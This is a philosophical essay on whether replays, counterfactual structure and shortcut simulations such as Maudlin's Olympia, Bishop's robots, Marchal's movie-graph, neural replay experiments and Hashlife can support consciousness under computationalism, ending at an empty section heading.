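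Klein later gave a different account of what is odd about the machine. *Olympia and Other O-Machines* argues that Olympia does compute, but belongs with Turing's O-machines, which are Turing machines with one additional basic operation, consulting an "oracle" that supplies an answer. The paper treats a machine's basic operations as the places where one could intervene. In Klara, we could interfere with the reading of a trough or the choice of the next state, and the later steps would follow from that change. A machine that merely reproduces a prepared series of changes doesn't have the same set of operations, even if it would have behaved like an ordinary Turing machine on another tape. If a computationalist claims only that some ordinary Turing machine would be conscious, Olympia isn't a counterexample.

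This narrows the claim sensibly and explains why Klara and Olympia seem so different although they pass the same tests. But it also means that we can no longer tell whether a machine is conscious just from knowing that it satisfies a program's table of states and transitions. Maudlin had reached much the same conclusion, suggesting at the end that running a certain kind of program might be necessary for a mind, provided that the physical activity itself supports the counterfactuals.

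### One condition for replays and idle parts

Kanai and Ma turn that suggestion into an explicit condition. They require a system to have counterfactual structure, which counts only if the parts that carry it are also "load-bearing", meaning that they help to produce the system's current state. A replay fails because it has too few counterfactuals. Olympia has enough, but the parts that carry them do nothing. The system whose two variables repeatedly update each other passes, because the variable an experimenter would change to test a counterfactual is one that the system reads and rewrites on every step of the actual run.

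Kanai and Ma mistakenly call Olympia's armature the idle part. The armature is the part that moves, and nothing would happen without it. Applying the condition to the blocked Klaras instead gives the result they want. The Klaras carry nearly all the counterfactuals but produce none of the current state, so they don't count, which leaves only the armature, and that is a replay.

It is less clear that the condition follows from their definition of a division into states that belongs to the system itself. They say that idle parts fail the definition's requirement that interventions have systematic effects, but draining a particular trough always starts a particular copy of Klara in a particular state. The definition also requires that the present state and any intervention together determine the next state. Olympia fails this requirement if we leave the Klaras and their chains out of the description,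 because a machine with sound chains and one with rusted chains would then be in the same state but react differently when somebody drained a trough. This second requirement brings the idle parts back in, so the rule that excludes them has to be a separate assumption.

If inactive parts don't count, an ordinary computer may not implement its program either. Kanai and Ma define implementation so that the machine must match the program across all the inputs and disturbances for which the program is defined, not just along one run. Day's programmers might have written one routine for a breakfast at which the woman burns her hand and another for a breakfast at which she doesn't. On the morning she burns it, the second routine sits in memory and does nothing, like a blocked Klara. If that routine doesn't count, nothing in the computer corresponds to the transitions that the program prescribes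 for a cold pan, so the computer doesn't implement the program as written.

Day might do better if its programmers had written it to compute every simulated nerve cell at every step with the same few instructions. A cold pan would then only have sent different numbers through parts that were active anyway. Each cell in the ring of three also reads both neighbours at every step, so all of the ring's counterfactuals depend on active parts. For programs of this kind, the condition seems to leave enough structure to determine which computation is running.

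Even here, the answer depends on what we call a part. A NAND gate, a standard component of processors, outputs 0 only when both of its inputs are 1. The usual design has four transistors. Two connect the output to the 0 line when both inputs are 1, and the other two connect it to the 1 line when either input is 0. While both inputs are 1, the second pair is off, and we could remove it without affecting the output. If the whole gate is a part, it is active and all of its dispositions count. If each transistor is a part, half of the gate is idle, and the other half alone could not output 1 for any input. The same question arises for Klein's dispositions of the active material, because some of the material inside an active component may be idle.

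Larger parts create the opposite problem. We could treat everything that controls the water in Olympia (the arm, the chains and all the Klaras) as a single part. That part is active at every step and has all the dispositions that *π* requires, so Olympia would meet the condition. To exclude Olympia and keep the NAND gate, the condition needs a rule about how finely to divide a system. Kanai and Ma leave open what that rule should be. They note that integrated information theory has one, which selects the scale at which its measure of integration is greatest. But that theory also counts inactive parts, so adopting it unchanged would mean giving up the condition that was supposed to exclude the Klaras.

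## A robot, an optical computer and a brain made to repeat themselves

Maudlin's Olympia is a recording with idle machinery added. Other arguments start with a working system and turn it into a recording by small steps. Mark Bishop does this with a robot, Bruno Marchal with a computer that runs on light, and a group of neuroscientists with a human brain. At each step they ask whether experience could end while the system still goes through the same states.

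They all challenge Chalmers's claim that a videotape of his life would not be a cognitive system, even if it went through the same sequence of states as he does. He says the same of a wind-up toy. Each position of the toy's gears brings about the next, but the gears allow only one course, whereas earlier frames on the tape don't bring about later ones. His claim is about cognition, and he says in a footnote that Maudlin's question of whether unused possibilities matter to conscious experience needs a thorough treatment of its own.

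### Fixing the robot's input

*Counterfactuals cannot count* (Bishop, 2002) begins with a small machine from Turing. A wheel turns by a third of a circle every second unless someone applies a brake, and a lamp lights in one of its three positions. Each position therefore has two possible successors. But if the brake stays off for the next six seconds, a wheel starting in position 1 can only go through positions 1, 2, 3, 1, 2, 3, 1. A car's milometer can match this sequence if we let readings 1, 4 and 7 stand for the first position, 2 and 5 for the second, and 3 and 6 for the third.

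Bishop's claim is weaker than Putnam's. He argues only that, over a limited time, every ordinary object implements the trace of a given program running on a given input. This is enough for his argument if a robot's experience depends only on the states its computer goes through.

Peter Fletcher, a lecturer in computing and mathematics, objected that going through the right states is often not enough. For example, whether an automaton recognises a string of symbols as belonging to some simple language depends partly on what it would have done with other strings, so a rock that matches its states on one occasion has not recognised the string. In *Dancing with pixies*, Bishop replies that recognising a string may well depend on how the system would have handled other strings, but having an experience does not. He therefore needs a separate argument about experience.

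### Deleting what the robot never uses

Bishop imagines two robots. The first, R1, runs a program that copies the detailed organisation of a system known to have experiences. The second, R2, gets the same sequence of computational states from a rock or a counter by Putnam's method. A red square stays in view throughout, and both robots keep reporting that they see red. Anyone who thinks counterfactual structure is necessary for experience must say that only R1 experiences the colour.

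Bishop then turns R1 into R2 by replacing each branching instruction that depends on the input, one at a time, with an instruction that leads only to the step the robot actually takes. If R1 experiences red and R2 experiences nothing, the experience must either vanish at a single replacement or fade over several. Bishop finds it implausible that the whole experience could depend on one unused instruction. He finds fading implausible too, because the red would have to become less bright when the only change was the removal of states the robot never entered. He concludes that if computation is enough for experience, R2 experiences whatever R1 does, and so would any rock.

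Bishop models this on Chalmers's fading qualia argument, a version of the argument about replacing nerve cells one at a time. Chalmers concludes that experience survives because the organisation survives. Bishop's deletions change the organisation, so Chalmers can consistently accept his own argument and reject Bishop's.

Bishop also says that if unused instructions affected experience, the link would have to be non-physical, which would be a form of dualism. This goes too far, because the instructions are stored in physical memory, and a robot that has them differs physically from one that doesn't. It would be strange for experience to depend on a physical part that does nothing during the run, but that wouldn't mean it depended on something immaterial.

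The worry also applies to brains. In *Notes on consciousness. (IX) Why Integrated Information Theory fails*, Brette considers somebody looking at a grey picture while the brain's colour-sensitive cells are silent. According to integrated information theory, the person sees grey if those cells could have responded, but has no experience of colour if a lesion has destroyed them. Brette objects that "could have" refers to hypothetical states, not to the brain's present state.

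Bishop's deletions may also achieve less than he needs. The only branch in the small counting program is the test for whether its counter has reached 5. If we remove the test and keep only the steps the program takes, we get four additions followed by an instruction to print. This version is less flexible. If someone changes the counter in the third state from 3 to 2, the original takes an extra step and prints 12, whereas the new version prints 8. But the new version still adds, so if someone changes the total in the third state from 3 to 5, both versions print 12. To turn the program into a recording, we would also have to replace every addition with a stored result, and the program does perform those additions when it runs.

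In a table listing every total state of the machine, the altered state (3, 5) is just another row that this run never uses, so Bishop could reply that we can delete it. But a machine that adds has no separate part for that row. The same circuit handles (3, 5) and (3, 3), and we can't remove its ability to handle (3, 5) without changing something that is active when it handles (3, 3). So someone who thinks that only active parts matter can accept many of Bishop's deletions and still deny that R2 has experiences.

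### Clockwork and a damaged sensor

Bishop reports that Chalmers answered him at a conference in North Carolina in May 2001. Chalmers pointed out that R1 is sensitive to its input and R2 isn't, so R2 "merely acts like a clockwork toy".

In his rejoinder, Bishop imagines damaging the link between the original R1's camera and its frame store, the device that holds the current image as a set of numbers. The store now always contains a red square, whatever the camera is facing. R1 will report red every time, so it too acts like clockwork. But its program hasn't changed, and it reads the same numbers as it did when the square was there. Bishop concludes that its experience must be the same, perhaps like a person's hallucination of red, and that a lack of sensitivity can't by itself remove an experience.

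However, the damaged R1 has lost much less than R2. If an engineer wrote the numbers for a blue square into the frame store, the damaged robot would report blue, while R2 would still report red. Chalmers can treat the damaged robot as he treats a paralysed person whose senses have failed, by moving the boundary inward and counting the contents of the frame store as the input.

Bishop could then imagine further damage that also fixes the contents of the frame store, and then whatever reads the store. Chalmers could keep moving the boundary inward until the damage had removed every alternative. The robot would then be as limited as R2, and the two would again disagree about whether the lost alternatives mattered. The damaged sensor shows that a mind doesn't need a working connection to the outside world, which Chalmers already accepts.

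### A computation carried out by light

Bruno Marchal published his argument in French in 1988 as *l'argument du graphe filmé*, known in English as the "movie-graph argument". A graph here is a network of connected elements. As Standish presents it, the elements behave like simplified nerve cells, sit in a glass plate, and signal to one another with light. The network carries out a computation that, according to computationalism, is enough for a conscious experience.

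Because the network works by light, a film camera can record its activity. Marchal then cuts some of the connections and projects the film onto the plate with the same timing as the original run. An element that no longer receives light from its neighbour receives it from the projector at the same moment, and responds as before. He can keep cutting connections until the elements no longer affect one another. They still go through the same states, but the network no longer carries out the computation.

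Marchal next removes the plate, since it no longer contributes anything, and leaves the film running in the projector. Its lamp now has no role either, so he switches it off. The film is still moving, but motion is relative, so a film moving past a stationary observer is equivalent to an observer moving past a stationary film. If experience were still present, it would depend on whether somebody moved past a strip of film.

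Marchal concludes that computationalism is incompatible with the view that experience depends on physical activity at a particular time and place. He keeps computationalism and rejects that view, but others could do the opposite.

The weakest step seems to be removing the plate. Until then, a physical element lights up or stays dark wherever one did in the original run, so the elements' physical activity is the same. Removing the plate removes the elements and their activity, and leaves only images of them on film. Someone who thinks experience depends on physical activity need not think it also depends on pictures of that activity. Marchal can ignore this difference only if "the same states" means the same abstract pattern, whatever physical thing carries it. That premise is stronger than Maudlin's, which applies only to systems engaged in exactly the same physical activity.

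Standish finds a different difficulty, which is that the experience can supervene on the film without depending on it for its existence. By the usual definition, one thing supervenes on another if the first can't change without a change in the second. A different experience would have produced a different film, so the experience partly supervenes on the film. But the experience would have occurred even with the camera off. Standish thinks this is why Marchal refers to a time and place. Showing the film on Tuesday doesn't make Monday's experience happen again. On his account, the experience depends only on the filmed computation.

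### When the alternatives happen in other worlds

Standish also considers a reply based on the many-worlds interpretation of quantum physics, in which every possible outcome of a quantum event occurs, each in a different branch of the multiverse. A run with a fixed input in our branch then has counterparts in other branches with other inputs. Even a program without input has counterparts in which a physical error has changed its memory. The spare machinery in Olympia never moves in our branch, but it does in others, so it isn't inactive in the multiverse as a whole.

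Such errors would change the pan's temperature in Day's memory, as the engineers do. In a branch where stray radiation makes that change, a computer running Day responds to it and a replay doesn't. The computer and the replay therefore differ in what actually happens across the whole multiverse, even if they don't differ in our branch.

This reply rescues physical supervenience only for those who accept that experience can depend on events in other branches. If the spare machinery fails in another branch, the failure leaves no trace here, so it is hard to see how it could affect whether someone here has a toothache. The reply gives the unused possibilities a physical location, but it doesn't explain why they should affect this experience.

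Standish doesn't think the reply defeats Marchal's larger project, because Marchal also has the universal dovetailer, a program that runs every possible program by giving each a turn and adding new ones as it goes. A universe that ran it for long enough would contain every possible human experience. Its inhabitants could not tell what sort of machine was running the dovetailer, and Marchal concludes that the machine would explain nothing about the world they observe. The movie-graph argument covers universes too small to run the dovetailer for long enough.

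According to Standish, a multiverse is not small in this sense, because every possible human experience occurs somewhere in it. So computationalism conflicts with physical supervenience only if there is a single, roughly classical universe. If there are many worlds, the argument from the dovetailer applies instead, and physical matter again explains nothing about what we observe. Someone who appeals to the multiverse to save an ordinary materialist view of the mind would therefore have to answer that argument too.

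### Playing a brain's activity back to it

*Does brain activity cause consciousness?* (Gidon, Aru and Larkum, 2022) describes a thought experiment that applies similar steps to a human brain. It adapts Arnold Zuboff's 1981 story *The Story of a Brain*, replacing the story's devices with extensions of present laboratory methods. Nobody has carried out the experiment. The largest electrode array the paper mentions could record from 65,536 channels, whereas a human brain has about 86 billion nerve cells. However, researchers have used the basic technique on single connections. In the giant synapse of a squid, they replayed a recorded electrical pulse into one cell, and the next cell responded almost exactly as it had to the original.

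The argument starts from the working hypothesis that the firing of nerve cells causes consciousness. A participant looks at a green light and presses a button when she sees it, while a device records every pulse in every nerve cell. The experimenters then change her brain in three steps. After each step, the reader decides whether she still sees green.

In the first step, the experimenters play the recording back into the same cells. Electrodes hold each cell at exactly the recorded voltage and override any signals from its neighbours. Cell *a* fires and then cell *b*, as before, but this time the equipment makes *b* fire. The cells that control her finger fire too, so she presses the button. If we say that she doesn't see green this time, then something besides firing must matter, because the same firing accompanied an experience before.

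If we say that she does, the experimenters then block the synapses, through which nerve cells affect one another. Her cells have light-sensitive receptors, so shining a light on the brain disconnects the cells, and switching the light off reconnects them. Since the electrodes were already overriding the synapses, the firing doesn't change. Anyone who thinks that her experience ends here has to explain how blocking the synapses can end it when they weren't affecting the firing. The chemistry of the synapse might matter in itself, but this again means giving up the hypothesis.

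In the last step, surgeons cut the visual cortex free and then move it outside her head, while the electrodes keep replaying its activity. If her experience survives this, it should also survive further cuts, until every nerve cell is separate and in a different place. So we can't accept all three of these claims: the firing is enough for her experience, the replay reproduces the firing, and a brain scattered in this way has no experience.

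Gidon and colleagues suggest that we could also record and replay processes other than firing, such as calcium levels, the release of chemical signals, or the activity of the brain's supporting cells, and then ask the same questions. A replay can't reproduce the causal influence of one cell on another, because it replaces that influence.

### Where the experience might stop

Gidon and colleagues use the three steps to compare theories of consciousness. They think that several well-known theories give no reason why the participant should ever stop seeing green. Under theories that identify consciousness with the brain's electromagnetic field, it could change or stop when surgeons move the tissue and alter the field. Integrated information theory implies that consciousness ends at the first replay, when the cells stop influencing one another.

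They include global workspace theory among the theories that might allow a scattered brain to be conscious. According to this theory, information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely among its parts. A replay can reproduce the pattern of activity that accompanies a broadcast, but its cells fire without being affected by their neighbours. If broadcasting requires one part of the brain to affect another, it stops at the first replay, even though every cell still fires on time.

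The article also compares the brain with the heart. If we replayed the activity of every heart muscle cell, the heart would still pump blood, even though its cells no longer triggered one another. This suggests that a replayed brain would still produce experience. One reply is that pumping is something the heart does to blood, so it doesn't matter what makes the muscle contract, whereas experience may consist partly in what the brain's cells do to one another. Also, if surgeons scattered the heart's cells around a room, each could contract at the recorded time without moving any blood, so even a heart needs more than the right activity in each cell. Someone who accepts the first two steps can therefore reject the third without being arbitrary, provided they can say why the arrangement of the brain matters.

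The experiment seems unlikely to settle whether consciousness depends on activity or on cause and effect, although Gidon and colleagues describe it as a plausible and decisive way to find out. A perfect replay would produce the same behaviour whichever view is right. It forces the participant to press the button whether or not she sees anything. If the experimenters replay only her visual cortex, the rest of her brain receives the same signals as when she really saw the light, so she will give the same report. If the replay also leaves the same traces in her memory, she will later say that she remembers seeing green.

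The article draws a practical consequence for visual prosthetics, which let some blind patients see by stimulating the visual cortex. If experience depends on cause and effect between cells, precisely stimulating more and more cells could at some point weaken the patient's experience instead of improving it. On some theories, an animal would also suffer if researchers replayed pain-related activity in its brain, while on others it would feel no pain, as if anaesthetised.

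In *How much can we change the causality of the brain* (2022), a blog post responding to a preprint of the argument, SelfAwarePatterns doubts that the argument challenges the major theories, as the preprint claims it does. *The Neural Replay Thought Experiment*, also a preprint, extends the method by varying the physical form in which the recorded pattern occurs, and considers whether intelligence would survive as well as consciousness. The conditions that Kanai and Ma set give a computationalist a reason to reject the argument at an early step. They say that a film of a brain fails these conditions. The participant seems to fail them too from the first replay onwards, because if someone briefly changed the voltage of one cell, the others would still follow the recording.

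### A replay that doesn't intervene

A computationalist who stops at the first replay can say that the electrodes did what the synapses had done. Gidon, Aru and Larkum (2025), in *Does neural computation feel like something?*, describe a replay that doesn't allow this answer. They demonstrate it in a computer simulation of five nerve cells. They don't claim that these cells are conscious, and they invite readers to substitute any larger computation.

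Each of the five cells receives signals from three of the others, and two also receive signals from a simulated eye. Green light activates both inputs from the eye, and all five cells fire. Red or blue light activates only one input, and only one cell fires. The researchers recorded the voltages under green light and played them back through a device that measures each cell's voltage and injects current only when that voltage differs from the recording.

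When Gidon and colleagues replayed the green recording under red light, the device supplied the missing current and all five cells fired. When they replayed it under green light, the device injected no current, because the cells were already doing what the recording required, driving one another exactly as they would have with the device switched off. But the device would have forced the same activity under any other light, so they call it a "counterfactual eraser". They argue that, because the device allows the network only one possible sequence of activity, a functionalist has to say that switching it on can change or end an experience, even when it does nothing to the cells.

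This is a harder problem for functionalists than the 2022 version, because the cells still affect one another. It resembles Frankfurt's example about moral responsibility, which the article discusses. A man called Jones commits a crime of his own accord, unaware that a device in his brain would have made him commit it if he had changed his mind. Frankfurt concluded that Jones is responsible, even though he could not have avoided the crime, because the device played no part in what he did.

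A computationalist can say something similar about the five cells. If we draw the boundary around the cells alone, the device is part of their surroundings, and any current it injects is an input. The cells respond to inputs by the same rules whether the device is on or off. The device would hide those rules under red light, just as packing a glass in foam would keep it from breaking without making it less fragile. This fits Klein's earlier view that running a program depends on the dispositions of the active material.

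Gidon and colleagues would reject that boundary. They argue that the device is part of the machine because it makes some of the machine's states unreachable. But they also say that "green glasses", which turn everything the subject sees green, would not alter the computation behind the experience, although they too remove the alternatives. The glasses, they say, act on the input, while the device acts on the computation itself. The glasses resemble Bishop's damaged sensor, so Chalmers can use this distinction to answer that case. But whether the device acts on the input or on the computation again depends on where we draw the boundary.

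The perfect case may also be possible only in a simulation. Living nerve cells are noisy, and the noise would differ each time. The article acknowledges that a replay in living tissue would have to replace the present noise with the recorded noise. The device would then constantly intervene in the cells' activity, even under green light.

### What removing things gradually can show

All these arguments keep something constant while taking something else away, but they differ in what they take.

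| System | What stays the same | What goes |
|---|---|---|
| Robot | Its input, the states it enters and its reports | Its responses to other inputs |
| Optical network | The states of the elements, until the plate goes | The elements' effects on one another, then the elements, the lamp and the film's motion |
| Brain under the full replay | The firing of each cell and the button press | The cells' effects on one another, then their synapses, then their positions |
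| Five cells under the monitoring device | Their firing and their effects on one another | What they would have done under other light |

Even if no single deletion ends the experience, all of them together could, just as removing grains one at a time eventually leaves no heap. Bishop has a better reason for thinking that his deletions are harmless, which is that the robot never uses what he deletes. But if this is a good reason, it applies equally to deleting everything at once. Deleting gradually challenges anyone who thinks that the experience must stop at an exact point, but the argument still relies on the premise that unused parts don't matter.

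Whether this premise is true depends on the property in question. Suppose a ship makes the same calm crossing every day, and each night someone removes one of its lifeboats. The crossings stay exactly the same, but after enough nights the ship is unsafe, though no single removal clearly made it so. Its speed depends only on what happens during the crossing, while its safety also depends on what would happen in a storm. Bishop assumes that experience is like speed, and Chalmers has to say that it is at least partly like safety. Removing the lifeboats more slowly would not show which of them is right.

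A computationalist who requires only that earlier states cause later ones doesn't have to side with Chalmers, and can treat the cases differently. If engineers deleted the routine that Day would have used if the pan had been cold, each state of the woman's morning would still cause the next, so on this view her hand would still burn. If they instead overwrote the memory at every step with values from an earlier run, the same states would occur in the same order, but the heat of the pan would no longer cause the simulated pain.

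## A simulated world that skips steps

Nobody would overwrite Day's memory with recorded values except to make a point about minds, but programmers often reuse earlier results because looking up a result can be faster than recalculating it. Hashlife, Bill Gosper's method for running the Game of Life, reuses so many results that it can reach a state of a simulated world billions of steps ahead without producing most of the states in between. It is harder to classify than a replay because it also calculates any result it has not already stored.

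### Live cells and dead cells

The mathematician John Conway introduced the Game of Life in 1970. It is played on an endless grid of square cells, each of which is live or dead and has eight neighbours. A live cell stays live if two or three of its neighbours are live, and otherwise dies. A dead cell becomes live if exactly three of its neighbours are live. All the cells update at the same time.

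Suppose the only live cells are three in a horizontal row. The two at the ends have one live neighbour each, so they die. The dead cells just above and below the middle one have three live neighbours each, so they become live. The row has turned into a column, and one step later it is a row again. Enthusiasts call this pattern a blinker.

Some patterns move, such as the glider, a group of five live cells that reappears one cell further along a diagonal every four steps. Patterns called guns emit gliders at regular intervals. A stream of gliders can carry information, with a glider standing for 1 and a gap for 0. If this stream crosses a steady stream from a gun, and colliding gliders destroy each other, a glider from the gun gets through only where the first stream has a gap. The crossing then works as a NOT gate. With enough gates and a way to store results, one can build a computer. Gosper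 (1984), in *Exploiting Regularities in Large Cellular Spaces*, mentions the proof that Life on an infinite grid can compute anything a Turing machine can.

So if a computer can simulate a person, some Life pattern can too. Pruss (2024), in *Computationalism and subjective time*, concludes that if computationalism is true, the Game of Life can contain conscious life. The computer scientist John McCarthy, writing as JMC (1983) in *Gedanken Experiments with Life World Physicists*, discussed programming computers inside Life to be physicists who study their own world. Like Day, such a world needs no input.

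### Nested squares and stored results

A straightforward Life program keeps two copies of the grid. It works out every cell of the new copy from the old one, swaps the copies and repeats. Hashlife instead divides the grid into nested squares, each made of four squares half as wide, down to single cells. Tomas Rokicki explains in the programmers' magazine Dr. Dobb's that squares with the same contents can share one entry in memory, wherever they are on the grid. An empty universe 2³² cells wide needs only 33 entries, one for each size of square.

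A square can't determine the whole of its own next state, because the cells along its edge have neighbours outside it. But influence travels at most one cell per step, so a 4 by 4 square does determine what its central 2 by 2 square will be one step later. Hashlife works this out by applying the rule to the four central cells, then stores the result with the square's entry. Larger squares reach further ahead:

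| Square | Stored centre | Steps ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 4 by 4 | 2 by 2 | 1 |
| 8 by 8 | 4 by 4 | 2 |
| 16 by 16 | 8 by 8 | 4 |
| 256 by 256 | 128 by 128 | 64 |

To find the result for an 8 by 8 square, the program takes nine overlapping 4 by 4 squares from it. Their centres, one step later, fit together into a 6 by 6 block. The program then takes four overlapping 4 by 4 squares from this block, and their centres, another step later, form the 4 by 4 result. It builds the result for each larger square in the same way, from the results for thirteen smaller squares. Before computing any result, it checks whether that result is already in memory.

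Suppose an 8 by 8 square is empty apart from a blinker in the third, fourth and fifth cells of its fourth row. Three of the nine 4 by 4 squares are empty, so one calculation serves for all three. The other six differ from one another, so each needs its own. At step 1 the blinker is vertical, and the four squares from the 6 by 6 block are all new too. The program therefore applies the rule in eleven squares, only two fewer than without reuse. At step 2 the blinker is horizontal again.

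To continue, the program surrounds the 4 by 4 result with empty cells to make an 8 by 8 square. This is the square it started with, so the result for two steps later is already in memory. The program looks up that result, surrounds it with empty cells, and repeats. By step 1,000 it has looked up the result 499 times and has calculated nothing since step 2. The vertical blinker appeared at step 1, but not at steps 3, 5, 7 and so on up to 999.

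The savings grow with the size of the squares. Rokicki reports in Dr. Dobb's that Hashlife can advance a large, regular pattern called the breeder by a trillion steps and print the 22-digit number of live cells in less than a second. A processor takes longer than that just to count to a trillion.

### A throbbing hand

Suppose engineers build Day as a Life pattern and run it with Hashlife. There are only 2¹⁶, or 65,536, different 4 by 4 squares. If the program never discards a result, it will apply the rule of Life to at most 262,144 cells in total, however large the woman's world is and however long her day lasts. The rest of the computation consists of grouping squares and looking up results.

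Looking up results seems harmless at this small scale. A straightforward program could also use a table of the 512 possible arrangements of a cell and its neighbours instead of counting neighbours. Each state of the grid would still cause the next according to the rule, and the table would just be how the program follows the rule.

Larger squares raise a harder question. Suppose the woman's burnt hand throbs, and at every throb the part of the grid containing the relevant nerve cells, along with a wide enough margin, goes through the same states. Hashlife has to compute the first throb. When the second begins, the program may find the whole square in memory and skip straight to the state of its centre at the end of the throb. It then never produces the second throb's intermediate states, but the woman will later remember both throbs, as she would after an ordinary run.

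It isn't obvious whether she felt the second throb. Maudlin's supervenience thesis gives a reason to doubt it, because the physical activity during that throb is little more than reading an entry from memory. Yudkowsky could trace the entry back to a pain in the first throb, but he would find only one pain. On the other hand, the state at the start of the second throb does lead to the state at the end, in a way that follows the rule. If an engineer changed one live cell in the square beforehand, the program would no longer find the square in memory and would work out what followed. According to Gosper, changing one cell in a universe 2³² cells wide requires at most 33 new entries.

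Hashlife thus passes the test of the cooled pan, which a replay fails, but it leaves out some of the states that a replay includes. People who reject replays for lacking counterfactual structure can't reject Hashlife for the same reason. They need to decide separately whether an experience can occur if the states that make it up do not.

The program also computes events out of order. Regehr notes that two cells *n* cells apart in space can be up to *n* steps apart in time. Gosper found that the display was incomprehensible when it showed results as soon as the program obtained them, because time seemed to run at different speeds in different places, and sometimes backwards. A travelling pattern could vanish for a while and then reappear in several places at once. The program may also work out a square for a later time in one region and then reuse it for an earlier time in another. For example,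 an entry first calculated for the woman's kitchen at noon might supply part of her bedroom at breakfast time.

Pruss describes a world in which special particles follow the rules of Life across a spatial dimension rather than over time, with every effect simultaneous with its cause. If a computationalist accepts that a person could exist in such an arrangement, the order in which Hashlife computes states shouldn't matter either. The states Hashlife skips would still be a problem, because Pruss's arrangement contains every step.

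Gosper provided a way to recover the skipped steps. An observer can ask for any region at any time, and the program follows its stored squares down to the individual cells, calculating any results it lacks. If it already has the results it needs, the work grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. The middle of the second throb is therefore easy to obtain, but the program need not produce it unless somebody asks for it.

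### From Hashlife to the final state

In *Does a Simulation Really Need to Be Run?*, Regehr uses Hashlife to argue that a simulated world may not need to be run at all. He begins with compilers, which may leave out any work that doesn't affect a program's observable behaviour. For example, a compiler might skip applying the simulated world's rules in a large empty area. Regehr argues that the inhabitants could not feel the difference, and he thinks the same is true of Hashlife because it doesn't change the rules of their universe.

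Regehr then considers a simulated universe that provably runs down to a known steady state, perhaps through something like the second law of thermodynamics. A program could replace the universe's starting state with its final state in a single step. He says that this differs from Hashlife only in degree, so either Hashlife is unsuitable for simulating conscious beings, or it may be enough to set up a simulation's initial conditions without running it.

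The argument relies on the inhabitants not noticing the skipped steps, but this doesn't show that they experience those steps. If they experience nothing during a skipped step, they can't notice at the time that it is missing. When the woman later compares the two throbs, she is going by her memory, which would be the same whether or not she experienced anything during the skipped step.

Hashlife and the single jump also seem to differ in more than degree. Hashlife skips a stretch of events only after it has worked out the same stretch from smaller pieces, each of which it has calculated at some point. A proof that the universe ends in a steady state need not involve working out any of its history. We also can't recover that history from the final state, because different histories in Life can lead to the same state. For example, a single live cell and a pair of live cells both leave an empty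 grid one step later. The final state of a simulated world could therefore be the same whether or not a woman in it once burnt her hand.

Hashlife could also be given a memory that another machine has filled. If this memory held the result for a square large enough to contain the woman's whole world, one lookup would give the state at the end of her day. All the calculation would have happened earlier, on the other machine, as it does when a compiler works out an answer during the build. A proof of the final state, by contrast, may not require that calculation to have happened anywhere.

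One of Regehr's commenters says he never thought Hashlife really simulated Life, because it skips steps. He suggests that a program has simulated a person's death if it returns information about the death, or if someone could in theory retrieve that information. Jumping to the final state would then not count as simulating the death. But "in theory" is too broad, because anyone who has the starting state and the rules can retrieve the information by running the program. To exclude a simulation that nobody has started, the commenter would have to limit how much work the retrieval may take, and it is hard to see why that limit should decide whether someone died. Regehr answers that he doesn't believe observation makes a simulation real, though he accepts the idea as another possible diagnosis.

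Regehr himself offers six diagnoses. Self-awareness may be ill-defined, or make no sense in technical terms. It may depend on quantum effects that we can't simulate, or on God-given souls. We may lack programming languages and compilers that treat self-awareness as an effect they must preserve. The skipped steps may be too small to matter to beings as large as the inhabitants, much as quantum effects are too small to matter to us. Or, as Tegmark holds, every world that mathematics can describe may already exist, so that simulating a world only lets us view it. Regehr prefers this last diagnosis because he doesn't believe the others, and because it removes the need to explain why our universe's equations are special.

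A better compiler would not solve the problem by itself. C++ already lets programmers protect a variable from optimisation, but to protect self-awareness they would need to know which states it requires, which is the question at issue. The diagnosis about size has more support among the commenters. One points out that computers already run programs in very strange ways, including on encrypted data, and still produce the right results. But Hashlife's squares have no maximum size, so it can skip a whole throb, or a whole person in a sufficiently repetitive world, as easily as a blinker.

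The list omits the less dramatic possibility that an ordinary run produces experiences, a jump to the final state doesn't, and Hashlife produces them only for the stretches it works out. On this view, it is hard to say exactly how much a program may look up before an experience is lost. Regehr acknowledged in an added note that his puzzle resembles the paradox of the heap, but the clear cases can still differ without a sharp boundary between them.

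### Moravec's earlier use of the example

Regehr credits the Hashlife example to Moravec's book *Mind Children* (1988). In *MindChildren*, a short account of the book, ^z writes that Moravec explains the algorithm in four pages of the final chapter and then applies the idea to our own universe. Gosper had ended his paper by inviting readers to imagine that whatever implements our reality saves computation in a similar way. In *Re: TECH: Fractal Tardis Brains*, Hal Finney (1999) describes a related thought experiment in which Moravec imagines a world like Life running for so long that intelligent organisms evolve in it.

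Moravec's 1998 essay makes a similar argument without mentioning Hashlife. He argues that if we stop a simulation and continue it on a completely different machine, only outsiders can tell that the new machine is slower or does its steps in a scrambled order. We can keep changing the implementation until only a clock and a book describing the world at each tick remain, and then we can remove the clock. Each change preserves the relations between events in the story, but Hashlife suggests a reason to stop before we reach the book. Its shortcuts still depend on the present state of the grid, whereas the book would describe the same morning even if someone cooled the pan.

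### Can anyone skip ahead in a life?

Another commenter replies to Regehr that some systems capable of universal computation don't let anyone skip ahead, so one must run the simulation. Stephen Wolfram proposed this idea, which is called computational irreducibility. Astronomers can predict a gas planet's orbit without following its molecules, but Wolfram argued that the only way to find out what some systems will do is to simulate them in detail. He strongly suspected that human brains are among these systems.

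In *Computational irreducibility and compatibilism*, Krumm and Müller (2021) report that Wolfram gave no exact definition of irreducibility, and they summarise a later one by Zwirn and Delahaye. By their definition, a function *f* on the whole numbers is irreducible if every efficient Turing machine that computes *f*(*n*) essentially also has to compute every value from *f*(1) to *f*(*n* − 1). The sum of the numbers from 1 to *n* is not irreducible, because a formula gives it directly. The state of a blinker after *n* steps is not irreducible either, because it depends only on whether *n* is even.

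The blinker shows that the commenter's reply needs some qualification. Life can perform universal computation, yet Hashlife routinely skips ahead in it. Universality implies that no method can predict the eventual fate of every pattern, but a particular pattern may still have a shortcut. Hashlife speeds up repetitive patterns the most and can be slower than an ordinary program on chaotic ones. A brain may well resemble the chaotic patterns, but nobody has proved that it does.

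A result by Seth Lloyd has similar limits. He treats anything that makes decisions as a Turing machine and adapts the halting problem proof to show that any general method for finding out what such machines decide within a time *T* must sometimes take longer than *T*. This applies only to general methods, and only in some cases, so a particular person's decisions could still be easy to predict.

Even if the middle of Day is irreducible, its end may be easy to predict. Working out the woman's thoughts at noon might require simulating her whole morning, but the programmers know that it will print "done". Irreducibility rules out a quick way to find the states Regehr proposes to skip, but it still allows his single jump, which he proposed only for worlds whose final state someone can prove.

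### John the cook

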